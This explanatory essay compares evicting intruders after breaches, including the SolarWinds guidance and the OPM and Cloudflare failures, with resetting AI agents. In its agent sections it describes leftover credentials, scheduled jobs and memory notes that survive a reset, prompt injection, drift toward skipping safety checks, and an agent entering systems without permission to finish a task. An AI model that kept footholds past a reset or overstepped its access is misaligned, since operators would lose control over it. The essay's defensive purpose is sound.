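# What evicting intruders after breaches teaches about resetting AI agents

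## What do evicting an intruder and resetting an agent have in common?

In computer security, eviction means removing an intruder from a set of systems, along with every means of getting back in. Defenders attempt it late in their response to a breach, after they have noticed the intruder and limited the damage. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, credentials and often a stored memory, which lets it carry out long tasks, such as repairing software or sorting a company's mail, without a person approving every step. Operators of agents have their own removal procedure, called a reset, in which they stop a running agent, clear what it has stored and start it again.

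An intruder and an agent may both have held passwords, altered files and started programs. After an eviction or a reset, the people in charge have to decide which systems within the intruder's or agent's reach they can still trust. This is true even though an intruder is a hostile outsider and an agent works for the people who reset it.

### The stages of incident response

Incident response is the organised handling of a security breach, which practitioners commonly divide into four stages: detect, contain, eradicate and recover. For example, an intruder at an accounting firm might learn a clerk's password and use it to install a hidden program on the payroll server. The firm detects the intrusion when someone notices a login at three in the morning and finds out that the clerk was asleep. It contains the intrusion by cutting the server off from the rest of the network. It eradicates the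 intrusion by deleting the program and disabling the clerk's account. It recovers by restoring the payroll from a backup, giving the clerk a new password and reconnecting the server.

The standard US reference on incident response is SP 800-61, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced a 2012 edition that described incident response as a cycle of four phases. That model suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and teams usually finished dealing with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the new edition divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Containment and eradication are both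 part of Respond.

Nelson and colleagues define containment as keeping an incident from spreading. Eradication means removing entry points and anything the intruder left behind to keep access, for example by deleting malicious software, disabling breached accounts and fixing the flaws that let the intruder in. Recovery returns systems to normal operation, and the NIST edition lists rebuilding machines and changing passwords under this step.

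Other guidance separates eradication from recovery at a different point. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps US civilian agencies defend their networks. Its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) put rebuilding and password resets under eradication. By contrast, a team that followed NIST's list and stopped after eradication would have disabled the breached accounts but not yet rebuilt any machines.

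In the notes to its *Eviction Strategies Tool*, a free planning aid for defenders, CISA says that practitioners often use "eradication" and "eviction" interchangeably, but it distinguishes the two. Eradication focuses on technical artifacts, while eviction is a coordinated effort against the person behind them to prevent re-entry.

### Ways back in

A persistence mechanism is anything left in a system that restores access or influence after a restart, a password change or a cleanup. A common example is a mailbox forwarding rule that keeps sending copies of the victim's mail to an intruder after the victim has changed the password. *Persistence*, a reference entry by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, defines the term about as broadly, as any access, action or configuration change that lets an intruder keep a foothold. Malicious software is therefore only one form of persistence.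 A copied password can also let an intruder back in, and it leaves nothing on the machine for a scanner to find.

A credential is whatever a person or program presents to prove its identity to a system, such as the password for an online bank account. Many systems check a credential once and then issue a token, a digital pass that stands in for it for a time. A token lets someone keep a webmail page open all week without re-entering the password. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*, tokens and similar objects authenticate devices and software services as well as people. Some work for whoever holds them. NIST calls a statement of identity a "bearer assertion" if its holder can present it as proof without anything else, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires or the issuer cancels it.

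A network's identity system is the set of servers and keys that establish who is who on the network and issue credentials. An office worker uses one when a single password on the company login page opens mail, calendar and payroll. The system marks its tokens as genuine with a secret called a signing key, and anyone who holds that key can forge them. Similarly, a stolen hotel card opens one room until checkout, but a thief who takes the machine that encodes the cards can make one for any room in the building.

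Attackers have targeted these secrets. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), cites recent incidents at major cloud providers in which attackers relied on stealing, altering or forging tokens. Galluzzo explained in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect, because the forged tokens look legitimate.

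Credential theft often leaves no trace, so responders consider a password, key or token tainted if an intruder or agent could have copied it. They treat a tainted credential as stolen, even if no one has seen it misused. The equivalent for machines is a rebuild, which replaces a system with a fresh one made from trusted sources instead of cleaning the old one. Wiping an infected laptop's disk and reinstalling everything is a small-scale rebuild, whereas an antivirus program would delete only the files it recognised.

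### Why eradication is harder than containment

Containment can isolate a whole machine at once. When the accounting firm unplugs its payroll server, it cuts off everything on the machine, including things nobody has found. But a responder who eradicates by cleaning deletes items one at a time, and so has to know what every item is and where it is.

Some intruders watch the defenders and change their methods once they see a reaction, so CISA advises agencies to build as complete a picture as they can before they begin containment. This leaves the intruder inside for longer. Nelson and colleagues describe a related conflict between watching an attacker to learn more and getting back to normal quickly.

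Whether eradication succeeds depends on how completely defenders have identified the intruder's access. CISA asks agencies to account for every means of persistent access before they begin, and warns that intruders often have several and can use one to return to areas defenders believe are clean. This accounting is difficult, and Nelson and colleagues call judging an incident's magnitude one of the most challenging parts of the work. They recommend searching other potential targets as well as the machines already known to be affected, because a superficial search can let the incident continue indefinitely in places no one has checked.

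The order of the steps matters too. When CISA released its eviction tool, the trade outlet MeriTalk quoted a statement that organisations have struggled to identify the right steps and the correct sequence for evicting advanced intruders. A defender enters the techniques observed in the investigation, and the tool returns a list of countermeasures. The plan can be no more complete than those observations, although CISA also supplies templates of the techniques used in particular campaigns, which can prompt a defender to look for techniques not yet found locally.

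Both tasks also require deciding when to stop. Under CISA's playbook, an agency moves on to recovery if it detects no new adversary activity after eradication, and returns to analysis if activity reappears. But a lack of activity is weak evidence that eradication worked, since a dormant back door produces none. To address this, CISA advises agencies to allow adequate time, keep monitoring and consider an independent test. These steps make it less likely that a back door is missed, but they don't rule it out.

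The remaining problem is unknown persistence, meaning persistence mechanisms that investigators have not found and that may or may not exist. A responder cannot delete these individually, but can replace the things that might contain them. Nelson and colleagues write that when the intruder is highly sophisticated and the full scope of their tactics has not come to light, it may be necessary to replace the hardware of all the compromised systems. This applies even if investigators have found no fault in any particular circuit board, because they may have missed something. The advice covers only systems already known to be compromised, and leaves open what to do about neighbouring ones.

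### What a light reset does to an agent

An agent has several parts, and a reset affects them differently. Its core is a model, whose trained weights are a large file of numbers. Each running copy of an agent is called an instance, and many instances can share the same weights. Ordinary software feeds the model text and carries out the actions it requests. The agent's memory consists of the context, which is the text the model can read during a task, and any notes the agent keeps from one task to the next. The agent also holds credentials for other systems and, over time, accumulates things it has made, such as files, user accounts and scheduled jobs.

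A light reset consists of stopping an instance, clearing its context and memory, and revoking the credentials and resources recorded as its own.

| Part of the agent | Effect of a light reset | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model | None; the next instance loads the same weights | Any tendency that came from training |
| Surrounding software | Stops with the instance and starts again with the next | Changes to its code or settings, if the agent could write to them |
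| Memory | Loses its context and stored notes | Copies in logs, shared documents or another agent's notes |
| Credentials | Those on record as the agent's own stop working | Others that it read, copied or created |
| Things it has made | Those on record as the agent's own go | Anything the records miss |

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a token for its code repository. While tracing a fault, the agent opens a settings file that contains the password to the customer database, and it later sets up a nightly job to rerun some tests. The operator then performs a light reset, which stops the instance, deletes its notes and revokes the repository token. The database password still works, because nobody issued it to the agent and it isn't on any list of the agent's credentials. The nightly job will also run again that night if nobody recorded it. All this can happen even if the agent meant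 no harm.

In incident response terms, stopping the instance is containment, though it is incomplete if the agent has started anything that runs without it. Clearing the memory and revoking the listed credentials is eradication, but only of the known items. Starting a new instance is recovery, and the new instance may well work on the same machines, with whatever the old one left there.

Better records would narrow the gap. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and other bodies told NIST when it asked for views on agent security. Several of them, including the identity company Okta, wanted agents to have unique, verifiable credentials with limited permissions that an operator can revoke at machine speed. Ericsson described agents as "new insiders", which fits the coding agent above, since it had a legitimate place on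 the network and came across the database password while working. The proposals would make the list of an agent's own credentials more reliable, but would do less about a shared password that the agent happened to read.

### Three occasions for a reset

Operators reset agents for reasons that differ mainly in how much has gone wrong, and in how much of it they know about.

The most common reason to reset an agent will probably be routine turnover. A task has ended or a new version of the model is ready, and the operator wants a clean start. Nothing suggests that the agent did anything wrong. The closest office equivalent is a contractor returning a laptop and door pass at the end of a job.

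Sometimes an operator suspects that something has gone wrong with an agent but isn't sure what happened. The agent may have behaved oddly, for instance by contacting a server that has nothing to do with its task. It may have read instructions that an outsider hid in a web page or e-mail, hoping the model would follow them as if they came from the operator. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent's goals may also have drifted because of notes in its memory. For example, a note to skip a slow safety check on one busy afternoon can, after many rereadings, become a habit of skipping checks in general.

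The third occasion is a confirmed unauthorised action, where records show, for example, that the agent used a credential outside its assignment or entered a system without permission. The legal definition that Nelson and colleagues use includes violations of security policies and acceptable use policies, so this can count as a cybersecurity incident even without an outside attacker. CISA's playbook is narrower. It applies to confirmed malicious activity and excludes incidents that responders believe result only from unintentional behaviour. An agent that broke into a system to finish its job is not clearly in either category. Intent affects the cleanup, because a party that wants to return has reason to hide its means of doing so. But the operator would still have to find and remove the coding agent's accidental leftovers.

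A light reset deals with what is on record. An eviction-grade reset assumes unknown persistence, so the operator also replaces every credential the agent could have reached and rebuilds every system it could have altered. CISA made the same assumption about the worst-hit networks after the SolarWinds compromise, an espionage campaign that the US government attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*, Goldstein said the purpose was to reduce the likelihood that the intruder "retains a foothold". OpenAI, which had to clean up after its own agents twice in July 2026, faced a version of the same decision. With both networks and agents, the operator has to decide whether removing what the investigation found is enough.

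## What did the SolarWinds guidance require, and of whom?

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor and manage the machines on their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, got into the company's build process and added a back door to several versions of Orion. SolarWinds signed the altered file with its own certificate and distributed it in a routine update, so customers who installed the update also installed the back door. The SVR was inside victims' networks by March 2020, and the compromise became known that December.

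On 13 December 2020, CISA told federal civilian agencies to rebuild every machine that Orion monitored. People often summarise the US government's response as an order to rebuild everything, but CISA withdrew this instruction 24 days later. From then on, an agency's duties depended on the results of an investigation of its network.

### How far the intruders got

Orion was a good place for intruders to hide. According to CISA's December 2020 alert, *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (AA20-352A), administrators commonly gave Orion sweeping privileges so that it could monitor the whole network. Anyone who controlled the Orion server could use those privileges on any machine that trusted its accounts.

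Once installed, the back door contacted a web domain that the intruders controlled, which security staff call beaconing. The intruders then chose which victims to pursue and directed the back door in those networks to a second server, from which they could issue commands. Beaconing therefore showed that the back door was present and working, but not that anyone had used it.

For most victims, the intrusion seems to have stopped at beaconing. In CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), the investigating agencies estimated that about 18,000 customers had received an affected version and that the intruders had followed up on "a much smaller number". SolarWinds put that number below 100, extrapolating from a sample of internet address lookups. The company had an interest in a low figure, but the government's statement also suggests one. CISA's acting director, Wales (2021), told the Senate in March that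 his agency had confirmed compromises at nine federal agencies.

By 15 December, technology companies had redirected the beaconing domain to a blocked address, which disabled back doors that still depended on it. This did not help networks where the intruders had already set up other channels. Some victims had never run an affected version of Orion. The SVR had got into their networks by guessing passwords or using poorly protected administrator accounts. Removing Orion was therefore not enough to evict the intruders from the networks they cared about most.

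### How a stolen signing key defeats a password reset

In some of these networks the SVR stole the signing key of the identity system, as CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) records, and used it to reach the victims' mail and files in Microsoft's cloud. The theft worked because of the way many organisations connect their office networks to cloud services. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020), an advisory from the US National Security Agency, describes the arrangement, called single sign-on. When an employee opens her webmail, the login goes roughly as follows:

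1. The mail service sends her to a login server that her employer runs.
2. The login server checks her password and perhaps a second factor, such as a code on her phone.
3. The login server writes a short statement of who she is and what she may do, and signs it with the signing key.
4. The mail service checks the signature against a certificate it holds for her employer, and lets her in.

The mail service never sees the password. It relies entirely on the signature.

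An intruder with administrator rights on the employer's network can copy the signing key from the login server. He can then write a statement that names the employee, sign it and present it to the mail service from anywhere. The mail service lets him in because the signature is valid. Changing the employee's password doesn't keep him out, because he doesn't go through the login server. He can also sign statements that name other people, including administrators.

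The security company CyberArk had described this attack three years earlier and called it Golden SAML, after the format of the signed statements. CyberArk's *Golden SAML* already notes that changing a password has no effect on the forged token. *Golden SAML Revisited* (Reiner, 2020) adds that organisations almost never change their signing keys, so a thief may keep this access for a long time. The attack also bypasses the second factor if the login server checks it, but not if the cloud service itself requires the second factor after receiving the token.

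A forger can also choose how long a token lasts. The default is one hour, according to MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials*, so an unusually long lifetime is one sign of forgery. Another is a cloud login with no matching record on the employer's login server. Reiner thought many organisations didn't know about the threat and weren't monitoring for it. The technique is still a threat, and Mathew (2026), in *The 'Ghost' in the Database*, calls it one of the most effective ways to forge identities in Microsoft's systems.

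The remedy is to replace the signing key, but Microsoft's *Advice for incident responders on recovery from systemic identity compromises* (2020) warns that the old key still works after a single replacement. This overlap is meant to give connected services time to switch over during ordinary maintenance, but after a theft it leaves the thief's copy valid. In Microsoft's procedure, the administrator replaces the main key immediately, creates a new spare, and sends both new certificates to the cloud to displace the old one. The administrator then checks that the old certificate is gone and cancels existing login sessions.

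Microsoft also advises victims to regain control of the office network and block the intruder's route to the key before replacing it. Otherwise the intruder can copy the new key.

The SVR had other ways to stay in the cloud without anyone's password. It attached its own credentials to applications that already had permission to read mail, and it added new login servers to the list a victim's cloud services trusted. An organisation could reset every employee's password and replace its signing key and still leave both in place.

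### From the first order to three categories

CISA can give binding orders to federal civilian agencies, but not to the Department of Defense, the intelligence community or private companies. It used this power in *ED 21-01*, its emergency directive of 13 December 2020. Agencies had to disconnect the suspect versions of Orion immediately and confirm this by noon the next day. They also had to remove every account and persistence mechanism they could identify as the intruder's.

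Required Action 4 came next, and it is the source of the "rebuild everything" summary. Once an agency had removed what it had found, it had to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised and "assume that further persistence mechanisms have been deployed". It then had to rebuild those machines from trusted sources and reset every credential that Orion used or stored. This was the broadest form of presuming unknown persistence, because it applied to every monitored machine, whether or not anyone had found something wrong with it.

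CISA's supplement of 18 December, collected in *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* (2020), distinguished the Orion versions that contained the back door from those that didn't. Agencies that had run a version with the back door had to keep it disconnected, isolate its backups and look for signs of the intruder. A supplement on 30 December required agencies still running versions without the back door to update them by the next day.

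On 6 January 2021 CISA issued Supplemental Guidance v3, which expressly replaced Required Action 4, the general order to rebuild. The new guidance required every agency that had run an affected version of Orion to investigate, and it sorted networks into three categories. CISA defined a network broadly, as all the machines that shared a trust relationship or any account credentials with Orion. In April, Supplemental Direction v4 added duties for the worst-hit networks.

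| Category | Which networks | Duties from January 2021 | Added in April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never ran an affected version | Update and secure Orion if still using it | None |
| 2 | Ran an affected version, but forensic evidence shows beaconing at most | Investigate and report to CISA; rebuild Orion and change its credentials before using it again | None |
| 3 | Ran an affected version and have evidence that the intruders did more | Investigate; keep the Orion servers disconnected and consult CISA before rebuilding them | Prepare for eviction; carry it out if the preparation uncovers more activity |

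The rebuild in Category 2 covered Orion and the server it ran on. Agencies no longer had to rebuild other machines on the network just because Orion had monitored them. In Category 3, CISA told agencies not to rebuild their Orion servers yet. It didn't give a reason, but wiping a server destroys evidence, and CISA wanted agencies to leave disconnected servers switched on if they could copy the servers' memory for analysis.

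The January text was narrower than Required Action 4, but an agency still could not place itself in Category 2 just because it had seen nothing suspicious. It needed forensic evidence and had to tell CISA how it had checked. Agencies that could neither carry out a forensic analysis nor search for known signs of the intruder had to "assume breach" and get help from a qualified provider. CISA also put a network in Category 3 if its beaconing had suddenly stopped before 14 December without any action by its defenders, as it would if the intruder had moved to a quieter channel.

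CISA's guidance to organisations outside the federal government was advisory and less consistent. CISA left its original steps in alert AA20-352A, with a note telling federal civilian agencies to ignore them and follow the directive. One of those steps still recommends rebuilding every machine that Orion monitored, but the same alert allows organisations in Category 2 to rebuild only Orion and carry on. A company that read only the older step could reasonably have concluded that CISA wanted it to rebuild nearly everything.

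### When the whole identity system is suspect

The alert also contains CISA's strongest statement about cleanup after a signing key is stolen. CISA wrote that if the intruder has obtained administrator-level credentials, or the organisation finds abuse of signed login tokens, dealing with individual systems, servers or accounts will probably not remove the intruder. In either case, the organisation should consider its whole store of identities and trust relationships compromised. If the compromise of identity is total, "a full reconstitution of identity and trust services is required to successfully remediate".

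Reconstitution here means re-establishing the accounts, keys and trust relationships used to verify identity. It is necessary because an intruder with the signing key can impersonate any account, including those created after the cleanup. An organisation must do this if it finds evidence that its credentials were compromised, such as forged tokens, even if it never ran Orion. Having the back door installed is not enough on its own to trigger the requirement.

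CISA discussed rebuilding the entire environment separately and in weaker terms. It called a full rebuild the safest action "in many cases", given how capable the intruder was, and wrote that recovery in Category 3 "may include" one. The alert was not formal guidance under the directive, so even a federal agency that met the trigger had to look to the directive for its obligations.

CISA referred readers to Microsoft's advice for the details of reconstitution. Microsoft considered the most secure option to be ending the cloud's trust in the office login server and managing identities in the cloud while repairing the office network. Organisations that kept that trust would have to replace the signing key using the procedure described earlier.

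Microsoft also thought an organisation could regain control with high confidence even if the investigation was incomplete, but only by seriously disrupting its business. In its experience, most organisations therefore chose to fix what the investigation had found. Microsoft gave no figures and didn't report how those organisations fared, so this is evidence of what victims preferred, but not of whether it worked. It does show that the strictest approach was unusual even among organisations with a serious identity compromise.

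### Who had to carry out an eviction

Supplemental Direction v4, which CISA issued on 22 April 2021 and published on 14 May, applied to agencies whose networks had run an affected version of the SolarWinds software and showed follow-on activity. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (AR21-134A) sets out the detailed instructions in three phases. In pre-eviction, the agency investigates and prepares the network. In eviction, it removes the intruder from the office network and the cloud. In post-eviction, it checks that the removal worked and strengthens its defences.

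Every agency covered by v4 had to complete the pre-eviction phase. Only those that found additional hostile activity during that phase had to continue to eviction and post-eviction. The deadline was 16 July 2021, or 90 days after any later discovery of follow-on activity. Agencies could depart from the instructions if they documented and justified their reasons. Those that couldn't finish in time had to submit a dated plan for the remaining work.

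This rule is in some tension with CISA's eviction guidance, which describes every step as necessary to fully evict the intruder from a Category 3 network. Under the rule, a Category 3 agency that completed pre-eviction and found nothing new had met its legal duty and could stop. Whether an agency had to evict therefore depended on how well it searched, even though CISA considered this intruder exceptionally hard to find.

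CISA partly made up for this with a presumption about credentials. During pre-eviction, the affected agency lists every credential that the Orion server used or stored, and traces which systems each one was used to enter. If it cannot confirm that all this activity was benign, it must proceed as though the intruder holds the highest level of administrator credential on that server, even without proof that anyone misused a credential. For example, an agency might find that an Orion administrator account logged in to a file server one night in June, and have no record of why. It would then plan for an intruder who could reach everything that the Orion server's most powerful account could.

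CISA closed the directive in January 2026 along with nine others, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*. CISA had decided that the directive had achieved its objectives and that changes in practice had made it obsolete. The announcement did not include the number of networks that had gone through eviction. The technical advice has lasted longer, and CISA cited the eviction guidance in March 2025 in its instructions for the double password reset described below.

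### The order of the eviction steps

CISA told agencies to complete the eviction steps in full and in the order listed. In shortened form, they are:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
2. Reset the master account of the office login system twice.
3. Remove the malicious software found during pre-eviction.
4. Check the software on routers and other network devices, and reinstall clean copies where possible.
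5. Cancel any second-factor devices that look suspicious or that nobody can account for.
6. Rebuild the machines that need it.
7. Regain control of the identity system, with separate administrator accounts and dedicated, secured computers for using them.
8. Replace all passwords, keys and other secrets.
9. Separate the cloud from the office network and clean up the cloud accounts.
10. Restart all servers and workstations, and verify that every step is complete.

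CISA didn't explain the whole sequence, but much of it makes sense given what the intruder could still do at each point. Disconnection comes first because it stops the intruder from watching and responding to the cleanup. An agency could leave unaffected machines online only if it could identify every compromised machine and privileged account, which is difficult when the intruder's logins look like ordinary work. Rebuilding comes before replacing secrets because a hidden program on an infected machine could record each new password as someone typed it.

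Microsoft was less strict about order. It said the order of its steps was "very situational" and depended on what the investigation had found and how complete it was. It also warned that fixing each problem as investigators find it can alert the intruder, who may then change methods or create more ways back in.

### Why agencies reset the master account twice

A system called Kerberos handles logins on a Windows office network. When an employee signs in, a central server called a domain controller gives her computer a ticket to present to file servers and other services. The domain controller protects these tickets with the password of an account called krbtgt, which no person uses. An intruder who obtains that password can forge tickets for anyone on the network. Security staff call the forgery a golden ticket, and CyberArk named the cloud version after it.

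Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* explains that the reset has to happen twice because the account stores its two most recent passwords. If the intruder has stolen password A, the first reset makes B the current password but leaves A in the history. The second reset makes C current, keeps B in the history and removes A. Large networks have several domain controllers that copy data from one another, and after the second reset none of them can use the stolen password to do so.

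Administrators also have to wait between the resets. Microsoft specifies ten hours, the default maximum lifetime of a ticket, or longer if the organisation has raised that maximum. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) adds that the wait lets the first change reach every domain controller in a large network. It also warns that the resets invalidate the tickets of applications that depend on the system, and that networks which have never changed this password may run into faults. The eviction guidance lets agencies remove known malicious software during the wait, but says they should not restart network devices until the resets have finished.

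CISA and Microsoft disagree about when to do the double reset. CISA put it near the start of eviction, before agencies removed even the malicious software they knew about. Microsoft's recovery teams typically reset the account after making sure all back doors are closed. Microsoft's order protects the new password by first removing anything that could steal it. CISA's order can offer similar protection if the disconnection holds, because a hidden program can't send the new password out, and the later rebuild should remove the program before the network reconnects. If an agency skips the disconnection or misses an infected machine in the rebuild, an early reset may be wasted.

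### Replacing every secret and cancelling cloud tokens

After the reset of machines and administrator accounts, CISA's guidance called for a step named "Rotate all the Secrets". This covered the passwords of all user, administrator and service accounts in the office identity system, the local administrator accounts on individual machines, and the administrator accounts on network devices. It also covered the shared keys that routers use to recognise one another, and the passwords of important systems that keep their own accounts. Microsoft recommended a more gradual approach, with the accounts under suspicion reset immediately after eviction and a reset of all the others planned over the medium term.

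The list also includes the secrets behind second-factor login. According to the alert, the security company Volexity had seen the same intruders use a stolen secret key to get past the second factor on a victim's webmail. They used the key to generate a browser cookie that made it look as if the check had already taken place. Changing every user's password would not have affected that key. Staff who log in with a smart card are not exempt either, because Windows stores a password equivalent for them that an intruder can steal and reuse.

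CISA told agencies to create cloud-only administrator accounts, so that an intruder in the office network could not use an office account to take control of the cloud. After securing their privileged accounts, agencies had to revoke all existing Microsoft 365 tokens, because a logged-in user's token can keep working after a password change. Revocation forces everyone to log in again, and Microsoft warned that it signs staff out of their phones and webmail. Agencies also had to review the applications connected to their cloud accounts, where they would find any credentials the SVR had attached.

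The post-eviction phase begins with a report on unfinished work and remaining risk to senior leaders, who then decide whether they are confident enough to reconnect to the internet. CISA told agencies to keep monitoring closely for days and weeks afterwards, because this intruder had shown "extreme patience". Agencies were to assume the eviction might have failed, even after they had replaced every secret on the list.

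### Which machines agencies had to rebuild

The eviction guidance is much more selective about machines than about secrets. CISA told agencies to assess each machine and gave them two questions to consider:

- Did a known action by the intruder alter the machine? If so, the agency should rebuild it.
- Did the intruder read data on the machine, with no sign of having altered it? If so, the agency may not need to rebuild it.

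If an intruder used a stolen password to install a program on one server and copy documents from another, the agency would rebuild the first server but might keep the second if investigators found no changes there. Under Required Action 4, it would have had to rebuild every machine that Orion monitored, whether or not the intruder had touched it.

The distinction exists because an intruder can compromise a password just by reading it, whereas a machine they have only read from gives them no new way back in, apart from any credentials stored on it. CISA therefore told agencies to consider credentials found on a compromised machine at risk, and to treat any system later accessed from those accounts as compromised. An agency might keep a server but still have to replace every password on it.

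The phrase "no sign of being altered" is the weak point. A skilled intruder may change a machine without leaving a sign that investigators recognise, and the SVR worked hard to avoid leaving any. CISA had a more direct check for network devices, comparing the running software with reference values from the manufacturer, but still recommended reinstalling clean software on them where possible. An ordinary server changes constantly in normal use, so there is seldom one correct state to compare it with. The agency had to rely on its investigators for those machines, and they could mistake a server with a well-hidden back door for one that the intruder had only read.

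## How have evictions of human intruders failed?

Three organisations cleaned up after an intrusion and later found that an intruder still had a way in: the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the internet company Cloudflare and a US federal agency that CISA did not name. CISA also showed in a laboratory that an intruder might keep access after the cleanup a manufacturer had recommended to its customers.

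These evictions failed for different reasons. OPM expelled one intruder without knowing about a second, so its eviction was too narrow. Cloudflare knew which credentials an intruder had stolen but left four of them working. In the other two cases, the recommended fix did not remove a foothold deep in a network device's software.

| Case | What the defenders did | What survived | How long | What it allowed |
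|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, 2014 | Reset administrator accounts and took compromised systems offline | A second intruder's back door | 323 days from expulsion to discovery | Theft of files on more than 21 million people |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Replaced thousands of stolen credentials | One token and three service accounts | 37 days from theft to the end of access | Entry to internal documents and source code |
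| Ivanti gateways, 2024 | Factory reset | Full control of the device | No figure, as this was a laboratory finding | No known harm |
| Cisco firewalls, 2025–26 | Installed the manufacturer's fixes | A hidden program beneath the firewall software | Roughly half a year from the fixes to the intruders' return | Renewed access to a federal agency's firewall |

### OPM expelled one intruder and missed another

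In 2014 the systems of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) held the files from background investigations for security clearances, which can record an applicant's drug use, gambling problems or mental health treatment.

On 20 March 2014 the government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) that data was leaving its network. According to Krebs on Security (2016), which draws on a report for the House Oversight Committee, OPM and US-CERT then watched the intruder, whom the report calls Hacker X1, to learn more about the operation. When X1 installed software on several database administrators' computers to record what they typed, OPM decided to evict X1.

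OPM called its plan to evict the intruder X1 the Big Bang. According to CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*, the agency reset administrator accounts, created new accounts for users whose old ones X1 had compromised, and took compromised systems offline. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the operation to 27 May and describes it as a success against X1.

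But a second intruder, Hacker X2, had entered on 7 May. X2 logged in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that did background investigations for OPM, then installed malware and created a back door. OPM didn't know about any of this, so the Big Bang left the malware and back door in place.

X2 then took the files that OPM had been trying to protect from X1. FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015) gives exact dates for the first two thefts, from the investigators' own timeline:

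- **3 July 2014:** X2 began copying the background files, 37 days after the Big Bang, and continued into August. The files covered 21.5 million people.
- **15 December 2014:** X2 copied 4.2 million personnel records from an Interior Department data centre that stored them for OPM.
- **About 26 March 2015:** X2 took fingerprint data, which Krebs on Security puts at 5.6 million people.

On 11 July 2014, OPM told its staff in a notice headed *No Loss of PII Reported in OPM Network Breach* that neither it nor US-CERT had identified any loss of personal information (OPM, 2014). By then, the first theft was under way, and X2 had been copying the background files for eight days. OPM did not notify US-CERT of the suspicious traffic that exposed X2 until 15 April 2015, after a contractor on its security team spotted it.

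The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concludes that the two intrusions were probably connected and possibly coordinated. Its reasons, quoted by CBS News, are that the intruders had the same target, similar skill and similar timing. This evidence is circumstantial, but whether the intruders were connected affects how to describe the failure. If X1 and X2 worked together, the eviction failed because the intruder OPM was fighting had a second way in. If they were unconnected, OPM evicted X1 but happened to have another intruder at the same time. In both cases, OPM had limited its cleanup to the activity it could see.

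Existing tools could have found much of what OPM missed. The committee's timeline traces the first activity linked to X2's thefts to December 2013, before OPM knew about either intruder. Malicious software found in 2015 dated the first known access to the network to July 2012. When OPM eventually ran a detection tool from the security company Cylance, an engineer said that it "lit up like a Christmas tree". The committee said poor records still left the details of the intruders' entry unclear.

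A wider reset, in which OPM replaced its contractors' credentials and rebuilt every machine that an intruder could have altered, would probably have removed X2's back door. X2 might still have returned, because on 5 June someone also installed malicious software on a KeyPoint web server, where an intruder could have looked for new credentials. The committee instead argued that requiring a second factor for remote logins, as OPM did in early 2015, would have kept the intruder out. A second factor would have made the stolen KeyPoint password much less useful on 7 May, but it offers less protection once an intruder has installed a back door.

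OPM's director disagreed with much of the committee's report, and the committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, declined to support it, partly because he thought it dealt poorly with the role of contractors. These objections concerned blame and how much the agency had since improved. A year before the report, FCW had published the dates of X2's entry and the main thefts, so the sequence of events does not depend on the committee's judgement of OPM.

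An operator of AI agents could make a similar mistake by resetting only the instance that behaves strangely. Another instance with the same access could carry on doing the same thing.

### Cloudflare left four stolen credentials working

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. In 2023 its identity system relied partly on Okta, a company that manages employee logins. On 18 October an intruder used a token stolen from Okta to enter Cloudflare's systems and compromised two employees' accounts. Cloudflare noticed the intrusion more than a day before Okta told it. In a post that month, Cloudflare wrote that its response team had identified the "complete scope of compromise" and contained the incident.

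The intruder had obtained thousands of credentials, and Cloudflare meant to replace them all. It missed four. As Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, explain, staff mistakenly believed that nothing was using them. They were:

- a token for Moveworks, an outside service, which gave remote access to Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database;
- an account for the planning program Smartsheet, with administrator rights over the bug database;
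- an account with access to Cloudflare's source code;
- an account for a separate cloud environment, which held no customer data.

The last three were service accounts, which programs use to log in to other programs. Even if "thousands" means only two thousand, Cloudflare missed no more than one credential in five hundred. Its reason for leaving these four alone was poor, because an unused credential is just as useful to a thief and is the easiest kind to cancel, since nothing stops working.

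On 14 November, 27 days after the October intrusion, someone began testing the stolen credentials. The next day, the intruder used the Moveworks token and the Smartsheet account to enter Cloudflare's wiki and bug database. The pages the intruder read included some about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

The intruder then prepared for an eviction. On 16 November they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so they could still get in if Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet account. On 22 November they installed Sliver, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Within about a week, the intruder had used the missed credentials to create two new ways back in, neither of which would have been on a list of what they stole in October.

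On 23 November the intruder added the Smartsheet account to a group of administrators, which set off an automatic alert. Cloudflare disabled the account 35 minutes later and found the false employee account 48 minutes after that. It removed Sliver the following day. If the responders had stopped after disabling the Smartsheet account, the intruder would still have had access through the false employee account and Sliver.

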